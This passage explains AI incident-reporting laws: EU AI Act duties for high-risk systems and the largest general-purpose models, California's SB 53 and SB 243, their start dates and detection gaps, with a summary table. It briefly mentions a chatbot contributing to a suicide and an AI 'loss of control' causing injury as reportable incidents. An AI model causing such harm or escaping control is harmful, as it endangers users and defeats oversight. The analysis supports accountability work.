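The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to actively collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use, and to report serious incidents to national authorities. A serious incident is, broadly, a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a major disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. Providers have 2 to 15 days to report, depending on the incident, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

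Sources give different dates for these duties because the EU amended the Act in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates them from 2 August 2026. The *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, give 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as education and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amended *Article 113* of the Act probably explains the difference. It keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, but the rules that define a high-risk system take effect later. Until then, the duties seem to apply to no systems, so in practice they start on the later dates.

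An assistant that people use for everyday advice is unlikely to count as high-risk anyway. The Act has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers must track and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the National Law Review confirms that the amendment didn't delay them. They cover a suicide to which a chatbot contributed, but not a quarrel between sisters or a gradual loss of writing ability.

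California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets anyone report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services through a confidential portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the form to include the reasons the incident qualifies. A member of the public must therefore make a legal judgement before reporting, which VAERS does not require. The threshold is also high. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A loss of control that causes death or injury also qualifies, among other incidents. According to CalMatters (2025), the public can't obtain the contents of companies' reports through records requests, so users couldn't learn from them that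 others had the same experience.

Another California law, SB 243, has applied to companion chatbots since January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, and from July 2027 they must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. These referrals don't depend on a complaint, so the count can reveal distress that nobody reported. But it includes only cases the operator's system detected, and it doesn't measure whether the chatbot made anyone worse.

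| Duty | In practice from | What the developer must know first |
|---|---|---|
| EU: monitor high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Nothing, since it has to collect data anyway |
| EU: report serious incidents in high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | That an incident has happened and is probably linked to the system |
| EU: track and report incidents with the largest models | August 2025 | That an incident has happened, though it must keep track |
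| SB 53: report critical safety incidents | January 2026 | That an incident has happened |
| SB 243: report crisis referrals | July 2027 | That a user has expressed suicidal thoughts |

SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Institute for Law & AI, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*). A developer that never discovers an incident therefore never has to report it. Such deadlines work for security breaches, which engineers will usually notice. But when users blame themselves for a harm, a careless developer will have less to report than a careful one. To change that, legislators could require the largest developers to follow up with a random sample of users every year and publish the results, including how many of the harmed users had complained.
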